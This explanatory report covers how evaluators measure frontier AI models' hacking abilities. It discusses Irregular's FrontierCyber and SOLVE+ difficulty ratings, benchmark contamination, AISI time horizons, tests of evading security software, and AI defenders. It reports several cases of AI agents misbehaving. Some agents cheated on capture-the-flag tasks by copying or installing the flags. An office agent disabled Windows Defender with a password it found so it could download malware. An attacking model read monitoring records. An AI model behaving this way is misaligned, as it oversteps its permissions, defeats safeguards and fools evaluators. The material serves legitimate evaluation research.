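Irregular's FrontierCyber suite leaves the attack path open, giving the model no hint about where to look in products that range from phones and routers to widely used software libraries. According to Irregular, each challenge specifies an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the product under attack, with its normal protections switched on. The objective is the result the model has to achieve, such as copying a file from a phone's downloads folder. The configuration is the starting position, including the model's access, tools, information and budget. In the downloads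 challenge, the model starts from an app that has asked the phone's owner for no special permissions.

Irregular had to build racks of phones, a way to reset each one to the same state, and instruments that record what happens inside them. Some of these instruments detect partial progress. For example, a web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a distinctive name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a flaw in the phone, even if it never reaches the objective.

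Success against an up-to-date phone is stronger evidence than success on a planted path, because the model has defeated protections that millions of people rely on, by a route no designer prepared. Failure is weaker evidence than it is on The Last Ones, whose designers know that a solution exists. Nobody can check in advance that the phone task is solvable, so a model that fails may lack the skill, or there may be no way in from that starting point. Irregular has to estimate the difficulty of each challenge beforehand, and it judges a model by the pattern of results across the whole suite.

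The suite also changes as its products change, so Irregular uses dated snapshots that record the challenges, product versions, starting conditions, success checks and scoring rules. Irregular compares two models only if they ran on the same snapshot at the same time.

Suppose a model breaks into a phone in June through a previously unknown flaw. Irregular reports the flaw, and the manufacturer publishes a fix in July. If another model attacks the June version of the phone in September, its training data may include the flaw. If it attacks the updated phone, the flaw is already fixed. Neither September result is comparable with the June one, so Irregular would have to run the older model again in September. This costs money and is possible only if the developer still provides the older model. Even then, the comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the newer model's training data may cover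 July and the older model's won't. Testing on up-to-date products reduces this advantage, because the published flaw no longer works on them.

Some challenges deliberately use an old software version with a known vulnerability. Irregular labels these challenges separately because turning a known flaw into a working attack is a different skill from finding a flaw.

An evaluator can go further and test models on an organisation's own systems. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its research platform, a duplicate for trying out changes. It found and fixed several real problems. This was useful to AISI, but the fixes meant that the next model would face a different system.

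### How solutions leak

Contamination occurs when a model gets an answer by some means other than the skill under test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways this can happen:

- Direct: the test itself is in the training data.
- Derivative: the training data contains the material from which the designers built the test.
- Temporal: the answer becomes public after the designers write the test but before the model's training ends.
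- Distributional: the test is new, but it follows a pattern that the model has seen many times.
- Acquired: the model finds the answer during the run, for instance on the web or in a file that the designers forgot to delete.

Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. Angulo and colleagues list cyber security as a field where derivative contamination is endemic, because experts document vulnerabilities publicly before anyone turns them into tests. Irregular's private scenarios probably have some derivative contamination too. A model that has read the public reports on an incident may recognise the general plan of the attack, although it still has to navigate a network it has never seen. The July disclosure in the phone example is temporal contamination.

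Lee and colleagues tried to measure how much memorised solutions raise AI agents' scores on capture-the-flag tasks. They entered agents in five live competitions, where no solutions existed yet, and ran the same agents on the old tasks in NYU CTF Bench. The agents solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the live ones. Some of the gap may be because the live tasks were harder. The researchers also told agents not to use prior knowledge of the old tasks, and the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. That instruction could have discouraged agents from using legitimate knowledge too, so the drop doesn't prove that they had memorised the answers.

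Their evidence of acquired contamination is much clearer. Giving one agent web search raised its success rate on the old tasks from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag directly. Once, the agent installed the software package that distributes the test set and read the flag from it. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. More capable models are presumably better at finding answers, so checking the logs has become more important.

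Developers also deliberately train models on published solutions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a mid-sized open model that gained 13.1 percentage points on three standard capture-the-flag sets after training on competitors' write-ups. The model may have become better at hacking, or just more familiar with the competition format. Results on public tasks of the same kind can't show which.

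### Private tests and outside checks

These results are a strong argument for writing new tests and keeping them secret. According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), the security company XBOW paid specialists to write 104 original challenges and kept them confidential until it released the set. It also put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in the files. The string makes it possible to detect whether the files have ended up in training data, but it can't keep them out once the set is public.

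A test also can't be kept fully secret while it is in use. Unless the evaluator has its own copy of the model, everything the agent reads and types passes through the developer's servers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) identifies this weakness in hidden test sets generally. The access agreement should therefore forbid the developer from training on the logs, and the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply.

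The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether a task was broken, whether the model found a shortcut or whether the network resembled a real one. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) objects that private tests give whoever runs them control over access, updates and scoring. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that secrecy also doesn't stop a company from testing privately many times and publishing the best result.

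Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a mostly hidden set of mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. According to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), it disclosed that funding only after OpenAI had announced its score. An internal review later found errors in some of the questions. Neither fact shows that OpenAI's score was wrong, but readers had to wait for Epoch AI to disclose both.

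Some evaluators publish half of a test and keep the rest private. Outsiders can then examine the published half, and a model that does much better on that half than on the hidden one has probably seen it before. This works well for a set of several hundred questions. It is harder with a range like The Last Ones, because half of an attack chain isn't a smaller version of the same test and the evaluator may own only two ranges.

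*AgentCyberRange* includes the public release of all eight of its networks and the software that runs them. Anyone can look for faults or repeat the results, but future models may train on the networks. Publication could also help people who want to build attacking agents. Jiang and colleagues collected 5,541 records of multi-stage attacks while building and testing their ranges, and suggest that the records could be used to train such agents.

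An evaluator that has to keep a range private can let a few outside experts inspect it under a confidentiality agreement, attempt the attack themselves and publish their opinion of the range. The evaluator can also publish the range once the best models solve it every time, because it is then of little use for measuring frontier models and outsiders can use it to check the old results.

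## Rating how hard a test is before running it

A pass rate depends on the tasks as much as on the model. A model that can do only easy tasks scores 80% on a suite of eight easy tasks and two very hard ones, but 20% on a suite of two easy tasks and eight very hard ones. Irregular would like to be able to report instead that a model reliably solves challenges at level 3, struggles at level 5 and can't solve level 7. That result would mean much the same thing whichever suite the evaluator used.

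Evaluators should rate the difficulty of the tasks before running the test, because afterwards they may be tempted to rate a task as easy just because the model solved it. Rating in advance also helps them choose tasks with a good spread of difficulty, so that the results don't bunch up at 0% or 100%.

One way to rate a task's difficulty is to let people try it and measure how many succeed or how long the first solution takes. This is expensive for a new task and difficult for one that has to stay secret. The other way is to ask an expert, which is cheaper, but two experts may rate the same task differently, one as "hard" and the other as "medium".

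### SOLVE

Irregular's SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits), published in 2025, gives the expert a fixed set of questions about four components: how hard the code is to understand, how complicated the vulnerability is, how hard it is to write a working exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the solver needs. Each component is scored from 0 to 10, and a formula produces an overall score close to the highest of the four. A challenge with simple code and an obvious vulnerability therefore still gets a high score if the exploit is very difficult to write.

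SOLVE rates a complete challenge rather than just the vulnerability in it, because the same vulnerability can be easy or hard to exploit. Exploiting it is easier if the solver has the source code or a hint, and harder if the program runs with few privileges and the solver needs a second flaw to gain more.

Irregular checked the scores against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian hacking competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it, both on logarithmic scales. The two measures agreed only to 88%, so a rating could hardly have done much better.

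This is encouraging, but with only 16 challenges, the 83% could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 94% in a larger sample. Irregular also chose the challenges itself and rated them after the competition, so the scores were not strictly predictions. The scores did about as well as the organisers' own labels, which ran from "beginner" to "hard". Unlike the labels, SOLVE shows where the difficulty lies and can put challenges from different sources on one scale.

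The rater has to know the solution, and the first version covers only challenges where the solver can see the code. It also cannot rate reconnaissance, deceiving an employee or carrying out a long plan, which a multi-stage attack may require.

### SOLVE+

SOLVE+, which Irregular published as version 0.5 in 2026, rates whole scenarios. It keeps vulnerability research and exploit development from SOLVE and adds four capabilities:

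- Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance.
- Operational security.
- Social engineering, which means deceiving people.
- Planning, orchestration and operational diversity, which covers holding a plan together and using a wide range of tools and skills.

The six capabilities break down into 21 sub-capabilities. Malware development was on Irregular's earlier list of offensive skills but is not one of the six. Irregular treats it as a mixture of ordinary programming, which other tests measure, and skills that SOLVE+ already scores.

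The scenario's designers first divide it into steps, then score the capabilities each step requires. They score reconnaissance on how widely the attacker has to search, how hard the information is to find, and how hard it is to use. A reference table describes each score. For breadth of search, a 0 means the evaluator supplies the target's details, and a 3 means the attacker has to search a few related sources in one environment. At 7, each discovery opens up new places to look, so the attacker can't plan the whole search in advance. At 10, the target reveals almost nothing and works against anyone studying it.

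A weighted average turns the sub-capability scores into one score for each capability. Irregular requires a colleague to review the scores before it uses a new scenario. It divides the scale into four bands:

| Score | Band | Who could solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 3.9 | Easy | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0 to 6.9 | Medium | An experienced researcher |
| 7.0 to 8.9 | Hard | An expert |
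| 9.0 to 10.0 | Expert | Someone with top research skills |

A scenario can score above 10, which Irregular suggests thinking of as work for a team of world-class experts.

The scores are still judgements, although the tables make them easier to explain. Irregular accepts that experts may score the same challenge differently. An evaluator can measure this disagreement by having two people score a scenario separately before they compare notes, which is a stricter check than having a colleague review finished scores. The rating also depends on how the scores are weighted. If the three reconnaissance scores were 9, 1 and 1, equal weights would give an average of 3.7, in the easy band, even though a newcomer would probably get stuck on the part that scored 9.

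### From step scores to a single number

Five of the capabilities get a score at every step. SOLVE+ combines them with this formula, in which c₁ to cₙ are the capability scores, n is 5, exp is the exponential function and ln is the natural logarithm:

step score = ln(exp(c₁) + exp(c₂) + … + exp(cₙ) − (n − 1))

The formula treats each score as the logarithm of an amount of difficulty. It converts the scores back into amounts, adds them up and takes the logarithm of the total. One extra point therefore means roughly 2.7 times as much difficulty, and the largest score has the most effect on the result. The subtraction keeps capabilities that the step doesn't need from adding to the total, because they score 0 and exp(0) is 1.

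In Irregular's first example, a step scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security. Exp(3.0) is about 20.1 and exp(1.9) is about 6.7. The three unused capabilities add 3, and subtracting 4 leaves about 25.8, whose natural logarithm is about 3.2. The need for stealth therefore raises the step's difficulty slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2. In the second example, two capabilities both score 3.0, and the step comes out at 3.7.

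The scenario formula combines the step scores in the same way and then adds a fifth of the score for planning and orchestration:

scenario score = orchestration ÷ 5 + ln(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ) − (n − 1))

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps. Orchestration can add at most two points, a limit that Irregular calls its current best estimate. Because the formula adds these points outside the logarithm, they multiply the difficulty of the steps by up to about 7.4.

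Irregular's published example is a ten-step exercise from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It imitates APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In the exercise, a victim opens a malicious document, and the attackers take whatever they can access and decide whether the victim is worth more effort. They then set up lasting access, steal passwords and move to a second machine.

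The hardest step is moving to the second machine, which scores 3.4. Collecting and removing data from the first machine scores 3.0. Orchestration scores 4.2, which adds 0.84 for a total of 5.4.

That total puts the scenario in the medium band, yet every step is easy. The hardest step contributes 3.4 of the 5.4 points, the other nine together about 1.2, and orchestration the remaining 0.8. A scenario with a single 5.4-point step would have the same total but test something very different. A model that failed that scenario would probably lack a technical skill, whereas one that failed the APT29 scenario might have every skill it needed but lose track of the plan.

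The step scores also show what makes each step hard. The two hardest steps are difficult almost entirely because of the technical work, and stealth adds little. Collecting data on the second machine scores only 0.8, mostly for operational security. Irregular warned in an early notice of SOLVE+ that a single combined score "may be misleading", and it recommends reading the separate capability scores.

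The total also depends on choices that the authors could reasonably have made differently. Irregular considered combining orchestration with the steps inside the logarithm, which would have given the APT29 scenario about 5.1. The total also changes with how finely the authors divide a scenario into steps. If they split a step rated 3.0 into two, each half has to score about 2.4 for the total to stay the same. If they rate both halves 3.0, the total rises even though the attack is unchanged. Differences of a few tenths between scenarios therefore mean little.

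### Expert time as a scale

AISI rates its separate tasks by how long they would take an expert, following METR. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it still succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 80%. To find it, the evaluator runs the model on tasks of many lengths and estimates how its success rate falls as they get longer. AISI reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

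The number of minutes an expert needs for a task is easier to understand than a difficulty score out of ten, and someone can check it with a stopwatch. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its tasks. For the rest it relies on experts' estimates, which may be too high or too low.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by almost three and the second by almost six. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out.

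Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks were no longer hard enough. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

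Six tasks are too few to show how reliable a model is on long work. A model that could solve 80% of all the eight-hour tasks AISI might have written would still have about a 26% chance of being able to solve all six that AISI did write. Running the same six again gives no information about other long tasks. AISI also has few human timings for these six, so the scale is least certain at the level of the strongest models.

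Other groups have found similar rates of progress. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reported a doubling time of roughly five months and a horizon of six minutes at 50% success for the best models of June 2025. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The firm put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

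The horizons themselves are much harder to reconcile. Opus 4.6 came out about eight months after Peters's first results. At a doubling time of five months, Peters's six-minute horizon would have grown to about 18 minutes by then, a tenth of what Lyptus found. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the tasks, the human timings and the set-up, such as Peters allowing only one attempt. A statement that a model can do "three-hour tasks" therefore needs to include the name of the test.

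### Human difficulty and machine difficulty

SOLVE+ and the time scales both measure how hard a task is for people. Irregular chose this because difficulty for models is a less established idea. Measuring difficulty for people also makes a score easier to relate to uplift, because a model that completes a step at expert level gives its user an expert's ability at that step. But a suite full of tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines would make a model look more capable than it is.

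Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave AI agents the same 17 new challenges as human teams in a live contest. Cryptography and forensics were easier for the agents than for the people, while reverse engineering was harder. Each of these categories had only three or four challenges, so one lucky solution could change the result for that category.

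One of the reverse-engineering failures also came mainly from the agent's environment, which lacked the screen that the program needed. The agent spent its whole budget trying to start the program. It solved the challenge after a person suggested studying the code without running it and helped with two smaller problems. The scaffold mattered at least as much as the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 of the 17 challenges with the best scaffold and three with the worst, so it may not be possible to rate a task's difficulty for a model with a single number.

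Larger studies find that human and machine difficulty are loosely related. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, inferred each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then compared this with how long the task takes humans. Human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. On the hacking challenges in Cybench, the agreement between predicted and actual human times was only 45%.

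Flaws in the human times may partly explain this result. Cybench uses the time until the first team solved a challenge in a competition, and teams may start late or attempt the most valuable challenges first. Liu and colleagues also left out challenges that no model had solved, so their result doesn't cover the hardest ones.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on ordinary computer work, not cyber security. It found that 76% of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours were hard for the agents, but so were 44% of those that would take less than half an hour. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, a high human difficulty rating is a fairly good sign that a task will be hard for a model, but a low rating doesn't reliably mean it will be easy.

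### Rating a challenge nobody has solved

SOLVE can't rate a challenge that depends on an unknown vulnerability, because nobody knows how complicated the flaw is until someone finds it. FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of real products, consists mostly of these challenges. Irregular predicts their difficulty from what it knows, such as how complex the system is, how closely researchers have examined it, how often they have found flaws in it, what access the model starts with and how strong the defences are. It sorts the challenges into easy, medium, hard and elite bands.

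For a phone, the rater starts by scoring the most similar software that can be scored, such as the browser if the attack arrives through a web link. The rater then applies multipliers to that score for the attack's entry route, its goal and the phone's settings.

Predictions of this kind can be quite inaccurate. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to predict difficulty automatically for 5,230 tasks from 17 test suites, including Cybench. Their method had a language model reason about each task, measured how uncertain other models were about each word of that reasoning, and combined this with other features of the task. The correlation between the predicted and actual order of difficulty was 0.40, where 1 would be perfect. It fell to 0.23 on suites the method hadn't seen. Irregular's raters know far more about a phone than this method could learn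 from a description, but they are also often rating something unlike anything they have seen solved.

After the runs, Irregular checks its predictions against what the models did. Experts examine the flaws a model found and the techniques it used, and give credit for partial progress. When a model solves a challenge from the hard band, the route it took helps experts tell whether the model is very good or the challenge was easier than it looked.

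A large gap between a task's predicted and measured difficulty can also be a sign that the task is faulty. Krsteski and Meyer looked at two programming tasks that an OpenAI audit had already criticised. The one with missing instructions was harder than predicted, and the one whose solution had probably leaked was easier. Two tasks are too few to show how often the method would wrongly flag a sound task.

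Irregular notes that the ratings also go out of date when people publish new techniques or manufacturers strengthen their products. The elite band is the hardest to check because GPT-6 Astra solved nothing in it, so the experts had no solutions to examine.

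## Testing whether a model can avoid antivirus software and other detection

SOLVE+ gives a step a higher difficulty score if it requires stealth, but the score doesn't measure whether a model is stealthy. To test that, the evaluator has to run security software on the network and record how it responds to the model's actions. AISI's The Last Ones range has no security software, and its Zero Energy range has no live security team.

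### The possible outcomes

For each run, the evaluator needs to know whether the model reached its goal and whether the security software raised an alert. There are four possible outcomes:

- Blocked: the software stops the attack, usually with an alert, and the model doesn't reach its goal.
- Detected but successful: the model reaches its goal, but the software raises an alert at some point.
- Successful with no alert.
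- Failed with no alert: the model gives up or runs out of budget before doing anything the software reports.

Strictly speaking, a model evades detection only if its attack succeeds without triggering an alert, but a detected attack that succeeds may do just as much damage. The company in the earlier example has EDR, but nobody watches the alerts at night, so a fast attacker could trigger every alert and still steal the customer database. A failed attack that triggers no alert is weak evidence of stealth, because a model that does nothing also triggers no alerts.

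Evaluators should also record how the model got past the software. It may have avoided doing anything the software recognises, or it may have gained enough control of the machine to switch the software off. Switching it off isn't necessarily stealthy, because a central security team could notice that the computer had stopped reporting.

### Designing the test

The evaluator first chooses a security product, version, detection rules and settings, and keeps them the same for every model. As with FrontierCyber's snapshots, this keeps comparisons between models fair, but the frozen version gradually becomes less like what companies use. An evaluator with enough time can run the newest model against both the frozen version and the current one.

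If a run produces no alerts, either the model avoided detection or the detector wasn't working. Before and after the model's runs, the evaluator can check the detector by running a scripted attack that it should report. The script should include network activity as well as a suspicious file, because a product can still scan files correctly when its login records have stopped reaching the central log.

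To measure false alarms, the evaluator has an agent do ordinary administrative work on the same network, for about as long as the attacks last, and counts the alerts. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) reports that Sophos, a security company, examined a week of data from its customers' computers and found that ordinary coding assistants were setting off rules meant for human intruders. Without a harmless control, the evaluator might treat alerts like these as proof that the software had recognised an attack.

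The evaluator should check whether the model reached its goal separately from checking the alert log. The invented customer record from the earlier example would work for the first check. For the second, the evaluator needs a copy of the log on a machine that the model can't reach. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that got into the network's monitoring system and read its records. A model with that much access might also be able to delete them.

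Finally, the prompt should tell the model whether alerts matter. If the prompt states only the goal, the alerts the model triggers reflect its default behavior rather than its ability to avoid detection. Running the test with and without an instruction to avoid detection would show the difference.

### One set of runs, several scores

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 20 times against a network with EDR, with these results:

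| | Alert raised | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 8 runs | 6 runs |
| Goal not reached | 4 runs | 2 runs |

The model scores 14 out of 20 (70%) if reaching the goal is enough, but 6 out of 20 (30%) if any alert counts as a failure. A report that gives only one of these numbers without the scoring rule could badly mislead readers. With 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% figure is roughly 15% to 52%.

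The 70% applies to a company where nobody responds to alerts. The 30% applies to a company that responds to every alert immediately, but only if the first alert in each detected success came before the model reached its goal. Suppose that in five of the eight detected successes, the first alert came after the data had left the network. An immediate response would have prevented only the other three, and the model would still have succeeded in 11 runs out of 20, or 55%. Evaluators should therefore record both the time of the first alert and the time the model reached its goal.

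Some scoring systems might deduct points for an alert instead of treating it as a failure. With half credit for a detected success, the model in this example would score 50%, the same as a model that succeeded undetected ten times and failed ten times, although the two would worry a security team for different reasons. Evaluators can also stop the run at the first alert. This saves money and measures stealth clearly, but they never learn whether the attack would have succeeded anyway.

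The results of the harmless control can also change the count of missed attacks. Suppose the ordinary administrative work raised an alert in 5 of 20 runs. About a quarter of the attacks that the software missed would then have an alert in the log by coincidence. If six attacks succeeded without an alert, the software probably missed about eight in total (6 divided by 0.75). It's better to read each alert and work out what caused it, but this takes an expert's time and some alerts are ambiguous.

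### Irregular's evasion challenges

In Irregular's evasion challenges, the model has to carry out a task while avoiding EDR or other monitoring. They are narrower than its network simulations, which also test whether a model can make sense of an unfamiliar environment and adjust its plan. The model has a limited number of interactions, and it succeeds if the flag appears anywhere in its commands, their output or its own text.

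This rule measures evasion only if an alert keeps the model from getting the flag, for instance because the software ends the run. Irregular's description of the challenges doesn't explain what happens after an alert, so a reader can't tell whether a success rate from this set is like the 70% or the 30% in the example.

Irregular tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for their 2025 system card, a safety document that OpenAI publishes with its models. It reported that neither model could solve hard challenges, and that they sometimes found information that would have given them further access but ignored it. Irregular concluded that the models posed no significant risk as tools for attack, but its summary of the tests has no separate result for evasion.

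The next release, ChatGPT agent, could use a web browser and a command line. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the company's own tests on simulated networks. In a scenario about gaining higher privileges, the new agent did slightly better than o3 without hints and worse than o4-mini, and it couldn't complete the attack even with hints. OpenAI described its results as a lower bound on what the model could do. The results are useful as history, but they measure progress through an attack rather than the ability to avoid detection.

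Irregular lists evasion among the areas it tested on GPT-5. It found the model better at planning and carrying out several steps, but unreliable. GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach and then abandoned it for a simpler one that did not work. Irregular's summary contains no scores and refers readers to the system card for details.

Outside testing has since become more visible in these documents. OpenAI's March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking has a section specifically for external cyber evaluations. GPT-6 Astra, a current model, improved much more on Irregular's whole scenarios than at evasion, so better planning doesn't seem to have made it much harder to detect.

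### The Windows Defender statement

Irregular's best-known evasion result came from a simulation of an ordinary office assistant. The company announced $80 million in new funding on 17 September 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) listed antivirus evasion among the threats it simulates. Co-founder Dan Lahav gave an interview the next day, and TBPN Digest's *Irregular emerges from stealth as an AI security company* (2025) reported that the company claimed to be the first to see an AI bypass Windows Defender, Microsoft's built-in antivirus software, and move between machines.

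Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* describes an earlier private demonstration in which an agent got past security software in a test environment. Sequoia was one of the two lead investors in the funding round, so its account is not independent. Lahav gave more detail that autumn in an interview with Sequoia, *Securing the AI Frontier*. He stressed that the product was "the real Windows Defender" but the test took place in "a toy environment", and that he didn't expect many such attacks outside tests yet.

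A written account, Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, followed in March 2026. It describes an agent that ran a backup server for a fictional company and downloaded files when employees asked. An attacker with access to the company's chat system asked it to download a file that was really malware. Windows Defender blocked the download. The agent tried to turn Windows Defender off but lacked the necessary rights. It then found an administrator's password in a script on the server, used it to disable Windows Defender, and downloaded the file.

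The defences failed, but Windows Defender did recognise the malware and stop it the first time. The agent then succeeded by switching Defender off, using a password that somebody had left in a file. Security products often have a setting that makes them harder to switch off, even for an administrator, so the result may depend heavily on how Irregular configured Defender.

The full report includes the agent's instructions and a transcript of the successful run. It also says that after the block the agent was very likely to refuse to continue. It doesn't give the model's name, the number of runs, or the version and settings of Windows Defender. The success rate could have been one in five or one in five hundred, and nobody else can repeat the test on a newer model and compare the rates.

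The accounts also differ. Lahav described a password for the company's cloud and gaining higher privileges several times, whereas the report describes one local administrator's password. The September claim included movement between machines, but the case in the report takes place on a single server. The accounts may describe different runs or different versions of the experiment.

Irregular emphasises that nobody told the agent to attack anything, and the instructions it published contain no such order. They did, however, describe downloads as urgent and say that the agent shouldn't accept errors "for any reason". This matters less for a test of evasion than for a test of the agent's intentions. The experiment shows that a model could find a way to disable a real product when it had a reason to, had a password within reach and wasn't being watched.

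### What one bypass is worth

A single bypass shows that one method worked once against one version of a product. If the manufacturer learns of the method, it can add a rule, and the same file or behaviour may be blocked the following week. The product may also keep monitoring a program that looked harmless at first, and can still detect it when it reads other people's data or contacts an unfamiliar machine. Even if the software misses this, an employee may notice something odd and ask a security team to investigate.

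Outflank, a company that carries out authorised attacks on clients' systems, spent three months training an open model to get past Microsoft Defender. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that the model succeeded about 8% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker who made nine attempts would have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once (1 minus 0.92 to the ninth power).

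Failed attempts against a real target may alert the defenders, which makes an 8% rate much less attractive. An attacker can avoid this by buying the same product and practising on it privately. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which an attacker had around a dozen AI agents writing malware and testing it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, each on its own virtual machine. The agents recorded every result and tried to improve on it. Sophos counted more than 70 evasion techniques, and the attacker later used the output to steal data and deploy ransomware.

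Sophos sells protection against such attacks, and it acknowledged that the techniques weren't new. The case still shows that a low success rate offers limited reassurance, because an attacker who practises in private needs only one method that works on the day of the attack. To simulate this attacker, an evaluator could give the model its own copy of the product and measure how many tokens and attempts it needs to produce a working bypass. A second test, on a network where defenders see every failure, would show how well the model does without a chance to practise.

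### Adding automated defenders

Security software can raise an alert, but on most ranges nobody acts on it. Human defenders are expensive and their performance varies from day to day, so some researchers use AI agents instead. These agents can watch the logs, change passwords, block connections and disconnect machines.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared attacks on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that companies can run on their own computers. Two of the networks came from MHBench, and each attack on them lasted an hour. The defenders were set up in one of three ways: one agent protected a single important machine, a separate agent protected each machine, or one central agent had administrator access to all the machines.

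The central agent and the one-per-machine arrangement each reduced the attacker's score to zero on networks of 6 and 30 machines. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending the larger network, the central agent cost $1.31 and the 30 separate agents cost $63. When only one machine was protected, the attacker still captured four of six flags on the small network. On the large one it captured between 18 and 21 of 30, compared with 20 when there was no defender.

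The zeros on the large network overstate the defenders' success, because their firewalls made every server unreachable. A company that did this would stop the attack but also shut down its own business. Any test with an active defender needs simulated employees or automatic checks to show whether people can still use the network, and it should deduct points from a defender that shuts everything down.

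The researchers also used two larger networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that builds them for military, government and business customers. Here the defender had 30 minutes to prepare, a map of the network and all the administrators' passwords. The results were:

| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | 11 machines lost in 4 hours 11 minutes (better of two sessions) | 6 lost in 12 hours 9 minutes | 11 lost in 4 hours 45 minutes |
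| Military | 16 lost over about 48 hours in several sessions | None lost in 6 hours 53 minutes | None lost in 4 hours 39 minutes |

The paper's headline claim is that defenders cut attacker success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% seems to be the six machines lost on the corporate network divided by the eleven lost without a defender. The range leaves out the weaker setups, including single defenders on the MHBench networks, where the attacker still got 60% to 70% of the flags, and alias2-mini on the corporate network, which saved no machines.

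The reduction from eleven machines to six is also uncertain, because the attacker took only six in the other undefended session on the corporate network, where some workstations crashed. The attack taking about three times as long is better evidence that the defender helped. However, the defender made a serious mistake by changing the staff's passwords but leaving the factory password on the monitoring system, and the attacker found the new passwords in the monitoring records.

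On the military network, the attacker had far less time in sessions with a defender. The researchers stopped those sessions because the attacker was no longer making progress, whereas it took three machines in an undefended session of just over four hours, so the defenders may well have made a difference. But the defender alias2-mini put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, and the researchers attributed its success mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place. With so few sessions, chance may explain part of the difference.

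Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will remain difficult as models improve, because the defenders will improve too. That would keep scores away from 100% but make them harder to interpret. If both sides improve and the attacker's score stays at 30%, a reader can't tell that the model has become more dangerous to a company whose defences haven't changed. An evaluator who wants to track a model's ability over time should use the same defender in every test, just as they would use the same version of an antivirus product.

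### Twenty trials on two networks

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) reused the corporate and military networks for 20 trials of about six hours each. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked in every trial, with instructions to imitate one of five well-known hacking groups, and the same two models took turns defending. The researchers counted all ten trials on the corporate network as wins for the attacker and all ten on the military network as successful defences or stalemates.

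Under the paper's rules, an attacker wins by taking control of the network's central account system or at least three machines, and a defender wins by losing no more than one machine. In two trials the attacker took exactly two machines, which met neither condition. The researchers counted the trial on the corporate network as a win for the attacker. They counted the trial on the military network as a win for the defender, because the attacker broke through only after the defender's session had ended.

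The researchers concluded that the layout of the network determined the outcome. This is plausible, because the military network is divided into sections that are hard to cross. But the two networks differ in many other ways, including their passwords, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The choice of defender clearly affected the damage. On the corporate network, the attacker took over an average of 4.6 machines when Claude Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was. The researchers thought the most useful thing a defender did was change the factory passwords on security tools before the attack.

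Both papers have authors from Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and from CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks. *Synthetic APTs* nevertheless declares no competing interests. According to the summary of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 on the corporate network. The approximate times in the paper, 20 minutes for alias2-mini and two hours for Claude Opus 4.6, make it about six times faster. The attacker still took over as many machines as it had with no defender. The papers do report these failures in detail, including one in which alias2-mini locked itself out of its own machine.

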